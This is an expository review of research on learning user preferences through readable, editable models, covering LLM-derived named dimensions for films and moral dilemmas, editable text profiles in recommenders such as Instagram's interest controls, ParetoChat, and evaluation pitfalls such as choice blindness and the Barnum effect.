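Cars have named attributes such as price, so a program can show a buyer the weight it gives to price and let the buyer change it. Films described by a plot summary have no such list of attributes. To compare them, a program can use an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues use an embedding with 4,096 numbers for each film. An additive utility over these numbers can predict choices, but a viewer couldn't tell whether a weight of 0.04 on number 2,317 was wrong. Twenty choices are also far too few to determine 4,096 weights.

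Their method, published in July 2026, uses a language model to find 10 to 15 dimensions that people care about, such as "humor intensity". A dimension plays the same role as an attribute, but a program has to work out each film's value for it.

### From reasons to named dimensions

The method builds the dimensions before any user arrives.

1. The program selects 100 pairs of films, ranging from very similar to very different.
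2. For each film in a pair, a language model lists five reasons why someone might choose it. The reasons have to be general tastes, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", that could apply to other films.
3. The language model merges these 1,000 or so reasons into recurring themes and condenses the themes into ten dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
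4. The language model compares films two at a time on each dimension, for example on which is funnier. It judges every pair in both orders, and the program discards judgments that change with the order. A statistical model turns the remaining ones into a score for each film.
5. A regression finds the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces these scores. This weighted sum is the dimension's direction in the embedding.

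The last step connects the word "humor" to the model, so the program can calculate how funny a new film is from its embedding. Changing the user's weight for humor then changes the predictions for every film.

The ten film dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and suspense. *Meet the Spartans* is the example for the low end of emotional depth, and *The Color Purple* for the high end. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions include moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

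### Turning edits into a prior

After each choice, the program calculates how the chosen film differs from the rejected one on all ten dimensions. It displays the three largest differences, relative to each dimension's range, as sentences about the user, such as "You aren't into action intensity." Each sentence uses one of five levels (prefer to skip, aren't into, are indifferent to, like, or love), depending on the size and direction of the difference. In one version of the interface, the user affirms or removes each sentence, and in the other, the user can change its level.

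The program then looks for the ten weights θ that minimise

−Σ log σ(uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

- In the first term, uₜ lists the differences between the chosen and rejected options in choice t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference in utility into the probability of that choice. The term is small when the weights make the user's actual choices likely.
- The second term penalises large weights, so that a few choices don't produce extreme ones.
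- The third term penalises weights that stray from θ̄, a prior built from the user's edits. A prior is a starting estimate that the choices can override.

For each dimension, θ̄ is the average of the levels the user approved, across all choices where that dimension appeared on screen. A removed sentence counts as zero. The program then rescales θ̄ to the same overall size as the weights it would learn from the choices alone, so μ sets how much to trust the edits compared with the choices.

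Suppose a viewer picks a film that has one unit more humor and one unit more action than the alternative but is otherwise equal. We can't tell from this choice which difference mattered. The viewer then affirms the sentence about humor and removes the one about action. With λ = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| Trust in the edits | Weight for humor | Weight for action |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 (choice only) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
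| μ = 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.61 |
| μ = 1 | 1.51 | 0.15 |

The edits are therefore soft constraints with a fixed weight, so their influence fades as choices accumulate.

The formula also gives a prior of zero to any dimension that never appears on the screen, so the program treats the user's silence as indifference. In the affirm-or-remove version, a viewer who hates action can only remove "You like action intensity", which again means indifference. Changing the level to "prefer to skip" would express the dislike.

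An affirmed sentence also repeats information from the choice that produced it. A user who affirmed everything without reading would still create a prior that reinforces the program's first guesses. Neither experiment included a control group for which the program affirmed every sentence automatically, so it is unclear how much of any gain comes from the users' judgment.

### The two experiments

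Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered both experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. After five practice rounds, each participant made 20 choices. In the dilemma experiment they chose the more ethical or understandable action, and in the film experiment they chose the film they would rather watch right now. A typical session took 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films. The researchers randomly assigned participants to only make choices, to also affirm or remove inferences, or to also regrade inferences. To measure held-out accuracy, they fitted each model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20.

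In the choices-only group, which tested the dimensions themselves, models predicted choices more accurately with the ten named dimensions than with ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 points on films.

Principal components analysis is a stronger baseline than random directions. It finds the ten directions that capture the most variation between options, whether or not a reader can interpret them. The named dimensions predicted better than these directions on dilemmas and about as well on films, so using readable names did not reduce accuracy compared with other ten-number summaries.

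The other two groups tested the edits. The table compares models with and without them, both using the named dimensions.

| | Gain in accuracy, tuned afterwards | Gain in accuracy, settings used live | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, regrade | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
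| Films, regrade | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

For the last column, participants compared two profiles of themselves on a six-point scale without being told which included their edits. Positive numbers mean they preferred the edited profile. All four groups preferred it and rated its predictions as more accurate.

The two accuracy columns differ because the program needed a value of μ to draw the profiles during the session, before the researchers had tuned it. It used 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, which gave the edits a lot of influence. Afterwards, the researchers chose the settings that worked best for some participants and tested them on others. On dilemmas, the best μ was nearly always between 0.01 and 1. The first column shows what a well-tuned system could achieve, but participants judged profiles from the system in the second column, so the mismatch between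 preference and accuracy on films extends to the regrading group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend running a pilot study of about 50 people to choose μ for a new subject. Designers who skip the pilot could lose most of the benefit.

Edits helped most when the models had few choices to learn from, so it would make sense to ask for edits after the first few choices and then stop asking. The experiments did not test such a schedule.

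### What the dimensions leave out

The ten dimensions cover 15.1% of the variation between the embeddings of moral dilemmas and 14.6% for films. Fifteen dimensions cover 17.2% for wines and 6.2% for chatbot responses, two subjects that Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test on people. Even the best ten unnamed directions would cover only about 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films, so most of the missing variation is lost because there are only ten dimensions.

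This does not mean that the dimensions miss 85% of people's tastes, because much of the variation between texts may not affect anyone's choice. But some of it does, such as the director and main actors, which are included in the text behind each film's embedding but not covered by any of the ten dimensions. A viewer who follows a favourite director has no sentence to affirm and cannot add one. A natural extension would be to ask users "why?", as coactive critiquing does.

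The names are also less exact than they look. When each direction was instead calculated from the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring films, the result was similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.70 for films (1 would mean the same direction). Participants also had help with the vocabulary. In practice rounds they judged, for example, which of two films had more emotional depth, and their answers were marked against the program's scores. Ordinary users would have to guess what the term means in the program.

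Some of the wording may influence how users respond. Most people would affirm "You prioritize moral integrity", and few would leave "You downplay moral integrity" in their profile, so edits on such dimensions could partly reflect how people would like to see themselves. More neutral names for these dimensions would reduce this risk.

### Text profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems have the same problem with unnamed features. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) describes a similar solution, proposed by Radlinski and colleagues in 2022, which bases recommendations on a short text about the user that the user can read and edit. They hoped this would let people correct errors, protect their privacy and control how the system represents them.

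In LACE, which *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) describes, users edit their profile by selecting or deselecting concepts. A prose profile can express finer distinctions. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes generating one from a user's reviews, so that the user only has to adjust a draft that uses their own vocabulary.

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, combine an editable text with a conventional black-box recommender. A language model reads up to 50 of a user's ratings and writes a summary of about 170 words on the genres, plots and themes the user likes and dislikes. One neural network converts the summary into a list of numbers, another does the same with the ratings, and training pushes the two lists towards each other. The system then mixes them:

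user representation = α × summary + (1 − α) × rating history.

At α = 1 only the text counts, and at α = 0 edits have no effect. The table shows recall, which is roughly the share of the titles a user later rated highly that were in the system's top 20 recommendations.

| | MovieLens films | Netflix films | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating history only | 0.300 | 0.515 | 0.171 |
| Text only | 0.307 | 0.483 | 0.150 |
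| Best mixture | 0.319 | 0.518 | 0.173 |

The mixture was at least slightly better than the rating history on all three datasets, but a fully editable profile reduced accuracy on two of them. On Netflix, replacing the written summary with simple counts of the genres a user had liked worked just as well.

Penaloza and colleagues then tested whether edits change the recommendations. In one test, GPT-4 rewrote each summary to swap the user's favourite and least favourite genres. The recommendations shifted to match, more strongly at higher values of α. In another, GPT-4 replaced one sentence with a few words about the themes of a film or book that the system had ranked between 100th and 500th. With α = 1, this typically moved the title up by tens of places. The effect is clear, but the title would often still be too far down the list for a user to scroll to.

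No users took part in these tests, so they show that the system responds to edits, but not that people can make useful ones. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) also checked edits without users, by adding or removing a colour or a category in clothing shoppers' profiles. According to two language models used as judges, at least 98% of these edits left the rest of the profile intact. However, a small change in the text could still have unexpected effects on the recommendations.

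A profile that feels right to the user may still lead to poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a text profile represented them and how well it worked for recommendations. This may be one reason to keep the behavioural data as well. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes text profiles in commercial use and treats them as a complement to embeddings of behaviour rather than a replacement.

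### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Instagram already offers such a control to the public. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" and "Tune Your Explore" screens, which Meta has also extended to Facebook. All the figures below come from Meta.

The screen lists some interests Meta has inferred, in short phrases such as "Reality TV". Users can remove an interest or add one in their own words. They don't see the rest of the recommender, which still ranks videos using hidden features. The list isn't a full preference model, because it doesn't determine which of two videos a user would prefer.

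A language model proposes the interests from recent activity. The system then searches the user's history for evidence and drops any interest with fewer than three supporting events. Interests that the user adds need no evidence. The system stores the user's edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority until the user changes them, so later activity cannot silently restore a deleted interest. The list always reflects these edits, but they only partly determine which videos the system recommends, because the recommender also weighs other signals.

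In a survey, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. They also gave reasons for rejecting the others.

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Had watched such content without being interested in it | 41% |
| The interest was temporary | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

The first row is a good argument for letting people correct the list. The system had accurate data on what these users had watched but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and more data of the same kind would only have increased its confidence in that conclusion.

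The 88.5% figure measures whether the displayed interests are right, not whether important ones are missing. In a separate test of the language model alone, about 81% of its first ten interests matched a list that users had checked and completed, but those ten covered only 29% of the list. This low coverage was mostly unavoidable because the lists contained many more than ten interests.

Adding an interest affects what users see. Among users who went on to watch more than ten videos, on average 79.6% of a user's newly added interests were followed by at least one matching video later the same day. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with parts of the system switched off. With the search for matching videos, the reserved places near the top and the ranking boosts all switched off, the share was 33.5 percentage points lower.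 These three parts therefore account for somewhat less than half of the 79.6%, although the two measures use slightly different definitions.

There is less evidence about removals. In another randomised test, Meta extended its existing filter to demote videos similar to a removed interest, and removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day. The test compared two versions of the filter, so it doesn't show how often a removed interest comes back.

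Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on them. People may add interests they admire more than they enjoy, or the system may know too little about a new interest to pick good videos. These figures compare different videos shown to the same group of users, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

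### Keeping the model outside the language model

A designer could skip the explicit preference model and have a language model make decisions directly from the user's sentences. The user could still edit the sentences but couldn't inspect how the language model weighs them against each other. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) propose using the language model only as an interface. It would help users put their priorities into words, while a separate model would store those priorities and their weights. Users could then check whether the system had learned them correctly.

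In a July 2026 paper on automated rules that make many decisions, such as how to allocate kidneys or donated food, Flanigan and Si argue that comparisons alone can miss what people want from such a rule. Suppose a program chooses someone's dinner every day, and the person wants variety. Asking whether they prefer pasta or curry tonight cannot reveal this, because the answer depends on what they ate yesterday. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be learned from comparisons of single cases, however many a person answers. The person can instead state the priority directly, in a sentence such as "I don't want the same thing twice in a week."

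Their proposed procedure works as follows.

1. Ask the person to describe in words how the rule should and should not behave.
2. Turn each priority into a function that scores possible rules.
3. Ask the person to compare outcomes in particular cases, and ask why they answered as they did.
4. Add any new priorities that these reasons reveal, and reinterpret the earlier answers with the longer list.
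5. Use the answers to narrow down the weights of the priorities.

The method resembles Wojtowicz and colleagues', but it takes the dimensions from the person instead of from a language model's guesses about people in general. That would help the viewer who has a favourite director.

Flanigan and Si also recommend letting people answer that they can't decide, since two strong priorities may conflict. In simulations with moderate indecision, a learner that used such answers had an error of 0.014 in its weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for a learner that forced a choice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking. Nobody has tested the full procedure, with priorities expressed in words, on people.

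*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) presents a working system with a similar division of labour. Ceyhan works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, and the system helps managers balance goals such as cost and speed. A language model turns a request into settings for an optimiser, which finds a solution. The language model then explains the result and the settings, and the user asks for a change or saves the solution.

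In one example, the program chooses among 14 delivery plans, and the user never has to choose weights for cost and time. When the user asks to balance the two equally, the program gives each a weight of 0.5, and the optimiser returns a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes per order. The user then asks for about 30 minutes, gets a 34-minute plan for €25,000, finds it too expensive and asks for something in between. The language model turns the two earlier plans into upper and lower limits, and the optimiser finds a 35-minute plan for €14,000.

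Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods. In the reference-point method, the user gives target values, and in NIMBUS, the user chooses which goals to improve and which may get worse. A language model played the user and could learn how much it valued a solution only by looking at it. The table covers four types of problem, with 120 runs for each method and each kind of preference.

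| | Solutions viewed, on average | Runs that found the best solution, weighted-sum preferences | Runs that found the best solution, nonlinear preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoChat | 5 to 7 | 41 | 29 |
| NIMBUS | 10 to 21 | 42 | 38 |
| Reference point | 9 to 25 | 47 | 56 |

ParetoChat required the user to look at far fewer solutions, but it found the best one less often, especially with nonlinear preferences. Telling the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds improved the results on the two hardest problems. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the user and interpreted the requests, which may have made misunderstandings less likely than with people.

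### When the translation is wrong

An explicit model protects the user only if the system translates the user's words into it correctly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that mistranslation is a risk in the second step of their procedure. They suggest that the system track its uncertainty about each translation and ask the user again when that uncertainty would affect a decision.

ParetoChat shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In a test on real data with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user first asked for a solution that minimised pickup duration, the time couriers spend travelling to collect orders. The language model produced a lexicographic model, which gave that goal strict priority over the others. The user then made the same request about delivery delay, changing only the goal, and the language model produced an additive model, a weighted sum with 0.8 for delivery delay and 0.1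 for each of the other two goals.

| Request | Setting | Total delivery delay | Total pickup duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weight 0.8 | 288 min | 633 min |
| Minimise it further | Weight 0.8 again | 288 min | 633 min |
| The same request again | Weight 0.9 | 285 min | 668 min |
| Use the lexicographic method | Strict priority | 285 min | 668 min |

The user had to name the mathematical method to get the intended setting. Even then, the result had slightly more pickup delay than the one before and was otherwise the same, because the company's optimiser does not always find the best solution.

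Ceyhan concludes that the system should always display its settings so that users can correct them. That helps people who know the difference between a weight of 0.9 and strict priority, but ParetoChat is meant for people who don't want to deal with weights. For them, the system could check its translation by asking a concrete question, such as "Would you accept 35 more minutes of pickup time to save 3 minutes of delivery delay?" A manager who says yes may want strict priority, while one who says no wants a trade-off.

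## Checking whether the corrected model is right

ILPref stops when the user is satisfied. This rule is easy to apply, and it leaves the decision to the person who will own the car. But it checks only whether the user endorses the model, and in the film experiment endorsement rose without any gain in accuracy.

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested a loop with a similar stopping rule on 360 people. Each participant used one of six feedback forms to help a program summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photos. After four opening rounds, the program chose new settings based on the participant's answers. From then on, participants could stop once satisfied, and the task ended after at most 20 rounds.

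For the articles, the aim was the shortest summary that kept the meaning. Participants' ratings rose over the rounds and the summaries got shorter. However, the paper's statistics show no significant improvement in four scores that compare a summary with a human-written one, although its text describes one of the four as improving. These scores are crude because each article had only one human-written summary, and a good summary can use different words. The summaries may have been as good as participants thought, but the ratings alone can't show this.

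People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds before stopping than those who compared two, though the two forms of feedback also used different search algorithms.

### Five measures of success

Besides endorsement, a designer can measure accuracy, stability, satisfaction with the final decision, and effort.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Ask whether the model describes the user | Errors the user does not notice |
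| Held-out accuracy | Predict choices that played no part in learning or correcting | A bad recommendation at the top of the ranking |
| Stability | Ask some of the same questions again later | A wrong model of a consistent user |
| Satisfaction with the decision | Ask after the user has lived with the car for a while | Better cars the user never saw |
| Effort | Count questions, edits and minutes | Whether the result was worth the effort |

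A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a buyer ranks cars by body type, then make, then price (low first), then transmission (automatic first). The model gets all of this right except that it puts high prices and manual transmissions first. It still predicts 540 of the 630 pairs correctly, or 86%, because body type and make decide those. But it recommends the high-priced manual, which the buyer ranks last among the six cars of their favourite body type and make.

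A related problem occurs in models trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the comparisons at random before training. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores for better and worse answers. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can change little even when the gap shrinks a lot.

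### How much 20 choices can show

Suppose the program sets aside 20 comparisons for testing, and the corrected model predicts 15 of them. The estimated accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.097,

or almost ten percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 53% to 89%. The model could be little better than a coin toss or very good. With 150 correct predictions out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 69% and 80%, but few buyers would answer 200 test questions.

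Comparing the corrected model with the old one is also hard, because the two usually agree. For example, one list might have body type first and price second, and another might differ only in swapping these two attributes. The lists disagree on 144 of the 630 pairs of cars, so only four or five of 20 random questions would distinguish them.

Asking only about pairs on which the two models disagree is more efficient. If neither model is better, the corrected one has an even chance of winning each question, and it would win at least nine out of ten only about 1% of the time. It would win seven or more 17% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that it is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues prioritized such pairs when they asked participants to rate each model's predictions. This test shows which model is better but not how accurate either is overall.

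Most users could not notice a realistic improvement on their own. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the largest gain from edits was 4.5 percentage points, on moral dilemmas, which is less than one extra correct prediction in 20. The researchers could detect it because they averaged over 146 people.

The designer should also fix the number of test questions in advance, rather than stop as soon as the model correctly predicts five choices in a row. A model that is right only 70% of the time has a 73% chance of doing that at some point in 20 questions.

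### Keeping test questions out of the corrections

A comparison that has helped the user correct the model can no longer test it. Suppose the model mispredicts six of a buyer's 20 choices. The program shows these six to the buyer, who edits the list until it fits four of them. The score rises from 70% to 90%, but the buyer may only have changed the list to fit slips, which are choices that contradict their real preferences. If 15% of the buyer's choices are slips, the rate that Moussa and Liu assumed in their simulations, then about three of the 20 are slips, and even a perfect model should score about 85%.

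Training and test data can also overlap in a less obvious way, through the user's edits. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a viewer who affirmed "You like humor intensity" after choosing between two films revealed which film they had picked. To test the model on that choice, the program must therefore leave out both the choice and the edits attached to it. The published accuracy figures are free of this overlap only if the researchers recalculated the prior without those edits for each test.

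A designer can avoid the problem with three steps.

1. Before showing the model, set aside some random comparisons that neither the learning algorithm nor the user will see again.
2. Let the user correct the model as often as they like.
3. Test the final version once. If the user sees the results and makes more corrections, collect new comparisons for the next test.

The buyer's later behaviour, such as which cars they shortlist, can provide test data without extra questions. But if the program's own recommendations produced the shortlist, the test is biased in the program's favour.

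### Asking the same question twice

Repeating some questions shows how accurate any model could be for this user. Suppose the buyer makes a slip with probability e each time, independently of the other answers. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

If e is 0.15, this comes to 0.745. A buyer who gives the same answer to about 15 of 20 repeated questions therefore slips about 15% of the time, and we can't expect any model to predict much more than 85% of their choices.

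The earlier accuracy of 75% therefore understates how often the model matches the buyer's real preferences. If it matches them on a share a of the pairs, its measured accuracy is 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.75 gives a ≈ 0.86. These formulas assume that slips are equally likely on every question, but people probably make more on close calls. They also assume that the buyer doesn't remember the first answer, so it helps to wait before repeating a question and to swap the positions of the cars.

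The direction of the changes also helps distinguish slips from a change of mind. If six answers change, about half towards the cheaper car and half towards the more expensive one, they are probably slips. If all six move to the cheaper car, the buyer has more likely changed their mind, since six independent slips would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.

A better stopping rule could therefore require that the user accepts the model, that it predicts new choices about as well as the user's consistency allows, and that all the models that still fit the data recommend the same car. For a single purchase, the last condition matters most, because errors that can't change the recommendation are harmless. Predictive accuracy matters more for a system that will make many decisions for the user.

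### Preferences that form during the questions

An answer can also be unstable because the buyer had no preference before the program asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often don't have a complete ranking in their heads and instead build preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the way a question is asked can reverse people's preferences. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Framing has similar effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews research showing that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same.

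The review also separates two problems that a standard statistical model of choice treats as ordinary noise. One is non-attitudes, where the person has no underlying preference to discover. The other is systematic variation, where the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or order of the options. A buyer who has never thought about transmissions might pick whichever car is on the left. If the automatic is always on the left, the program will learn a strong preference for automatics. Swapping the cars' positions would reveal the error.

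Preference reversals offer another explanation for conflicts between choices and corrections. Choosing between two cars may bring different considerations to mind than moving a weight on the screen. A buyer who always picks sedans but gives price the largest weight may have made no mistake in either task. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not study learned models, so their work suggests this possibility but does not show how often it happens.

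### Defending a choice one did not make

People may also accept a false account of their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they later said they had noticed.

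The researchers call this choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face in front of them, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, while others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice.

Later studies found widely varying detection rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes researchers made to ratings on a scale from sympathetic to unsympathetic.

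Wu's experiment comes closest to preference learning. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers, as people do when they provide training data for AI systems. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. A program that learned from these justifications would often have learned from reasons for an answer the participant had rejected.

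Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the researchers measured their pupil size. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified about 83% of the rest. Their pupils also widened after unreported swaps. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

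A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces, as many earlier studies had. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so they had probably failed to notice a larger share of those swaps than in the first experiment.

Under both explanations, a user who doesn't object to a wrong line in a displayed preference model may not agree with it. None of these studies showed people a model of their preferences, and a line such as "Honda over Ford" may be easier to reject than a photograph. A designer could deliberately reverse a line in the display and count how many users object.

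The result would show how reliably a user's endorsement indicates that a line is correct. Suppose 20% of a model's lines are wrong and users accept 95% of the correct ones.

| Share of wrong lines that users reject | Wrong lines among those they accept |
|---|---|
| 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% |

If users were as inattentive as the participants in the original face experiment, their approval would barely change the error rate. At the end of such a test, the program should restore the line and tell the user what it did.

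### Profiles that fit anyone

Vague descriptions are especially easy to endorse. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students the same personality description and telling each of them it was their individual test result. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. The description contained statements that fit most people, such as needing others' approval. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such descriptions the Barnum effect.

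Users of a car program would probably accept a sentence such as "You value quality but dislike overpaying" for the same reason. An ordered list is less prone to this problem because its claims could be false, but a list that starts with body type and price may still fit many buyers.

To check for the effect, a designer can show each buyer two unlabelled lists, their own and that of another buyer chosen at random, and ask which describes them better. If buyers pick their own only half the time, their endorsement does not show that the list describes them in particular. No published study seems to have done this with learned preference models. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared two profiles of the same person, so a general liking for flattering descriptions cannot explain why people preferred the edited one, but participants may have recognised their own edits.

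Explanations and controls can also please people without being useful. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues compared real explanations from a nutrition recommender with empty ones that said nothing about its reasoning. The 30 participants showed similar trust with either kind. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

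Neither study used a learned preference model that people could read and correct. A comparable test would give some users an editor whose changes appear on the screen but don't affect the recommendations. If those users were as satisfied as users with a working editor, satisfaction would not be evidence that the corrections worked.

### Evidence that corrections help

The best early evidence for showing users a model and letting them correct it comes from an email sorter called EluciDebug. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built this prototype for *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. It sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders and shows a bar for each word it uses to sort them. The user can add words, remove them or change their importance. The researchers call this explanatory debugging because the program explains its predictions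 and the user corrects the explanation.

Seventy-seven people had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. It started with only ten labelled messages. Forty people used the full version, and the other 37 could only label messages.

| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy score (F1) with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
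| Accuracy score (F1) with all words from the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of error. With the short list, each action by users of the full version improved the score about twice as much as each action by the other group. Users of the full version also liked their version more, and there was no evidence that they found it more work.

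When the researchers let the learning algorithm use every word (third row), the group that could only label messages did better, because it had provided almost four times as many examples. Corrections are therefore most useful when examples are scarce or hard to get. The difference in understanding may also be inflated, because only users of the full version could see a list of important words during that test.

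Kulesza and colleagues also recommend always honouring feedback, since people stop giving it if the program seems to ignore it. EluciDebug rescales the user's adjustments as new labels come in, so their influence doesn't fade. This also preserves mistaken corrections, but unlimited undo reduces that risk.

The full version in *Explanatory Debugging* added both explanations of the program and a way to correct it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied these separately in two experiments with 180 people each. The task was again to sort emails about hockey and baseball. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Within each group, some gave no feedback, some corrected the label, and some named three words the program should use.

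In the first experiment, the program was right only about 76% of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to use the program, while being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People who saw explanations but could not respond to them therefore had an especially bad experience.

Kulesza and colleagues had predicted that explanations without corrections would frustrate users, because users would see the faults and be unable to fix them. The result is consistent with this prediction but does not confirm the reason. If the reason were right, explanations should have been much less frustrating for people who could give feedback, but there was no significant difference. Participants' comments suggest that they were frustrated mainly by how bad the program was, which the explanations exposed. In the second experiment, with a program that was right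 about 94% of the time, explanations and feedback had no significant effect on frustration. But asking users for important words without showing an explanation lowered trust, compared with doing neither.

The program did not use any feedback during these sessions. It told participants it would use their feedback later, but they never saw the result. The first experiment therefore shows that people can trust a program more because it accepts corrections, even before those corrections have improved anything.

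Still, when the researchers later applied the corrections, the weak program's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. The gains were almost the same whether or not people had seen explanations, so in this task people could give good corrections without seeing what the program had learned.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) also tested explanations and corrections separately. Seventeen students answered questions about a program that gave explanations but did not accept corrections to them. The test of whether corrections improved the model used simulated users, who always gave the right correction.

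These tasks differ from preference learning because every email has a correct label that anyone familiar with the two sports can check. A car buyer is the only authority on their preferences and may be unsure of them. Still, people in a study by Morris and colleagues (2025) reported their own weights fairly accurately, and well-tuned edits in a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) usually improved predictions of people's choices. Corrections can therefore help with preferences too, but the gains were smaller than in sorting emails.

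### When the loop changes what the user wants

All of these tests become harder to interpret if seeing and correcting the model changes the user's preferences. Suppose a buyer initially ranks body type above price. The display shows that this means paying for an expensive sedan when a cheap minivan would meet their needs, so the buyer moves price to the top. Their later choices follow the new order. The model is now accurate and the buyer endorses it, but it would not have described their preferences before they saw the display.

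On one reading, the buyer has reached a considered preference, one they hold after thinking about what it implies. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of such thinking "reflective equilibrium", the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Letting the buyer revise both the list and the choices could support this process. Going back to the old model because it came first would ignore what the buyer has learned.

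On the other reading, the program has induced the preference. The buyer may have followed the display because it looked authoritative, or changed their choices to be consistent with it. Research on choice blindness shows that this is possible. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that when a card trick secretly replaced the option people had chosen, they came to like the replacement more within seconds, though the trick had given them no new reason to like it.

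A designer can test each reading. A considered preference should last without the display. A week later, the program could ask the buyer new questions without showing the list, explain how it had arrived at the list, present the best case for the old order, and let the buyer reconsider. If price stays on top, that supports the first reading, although habit could also keep it there.

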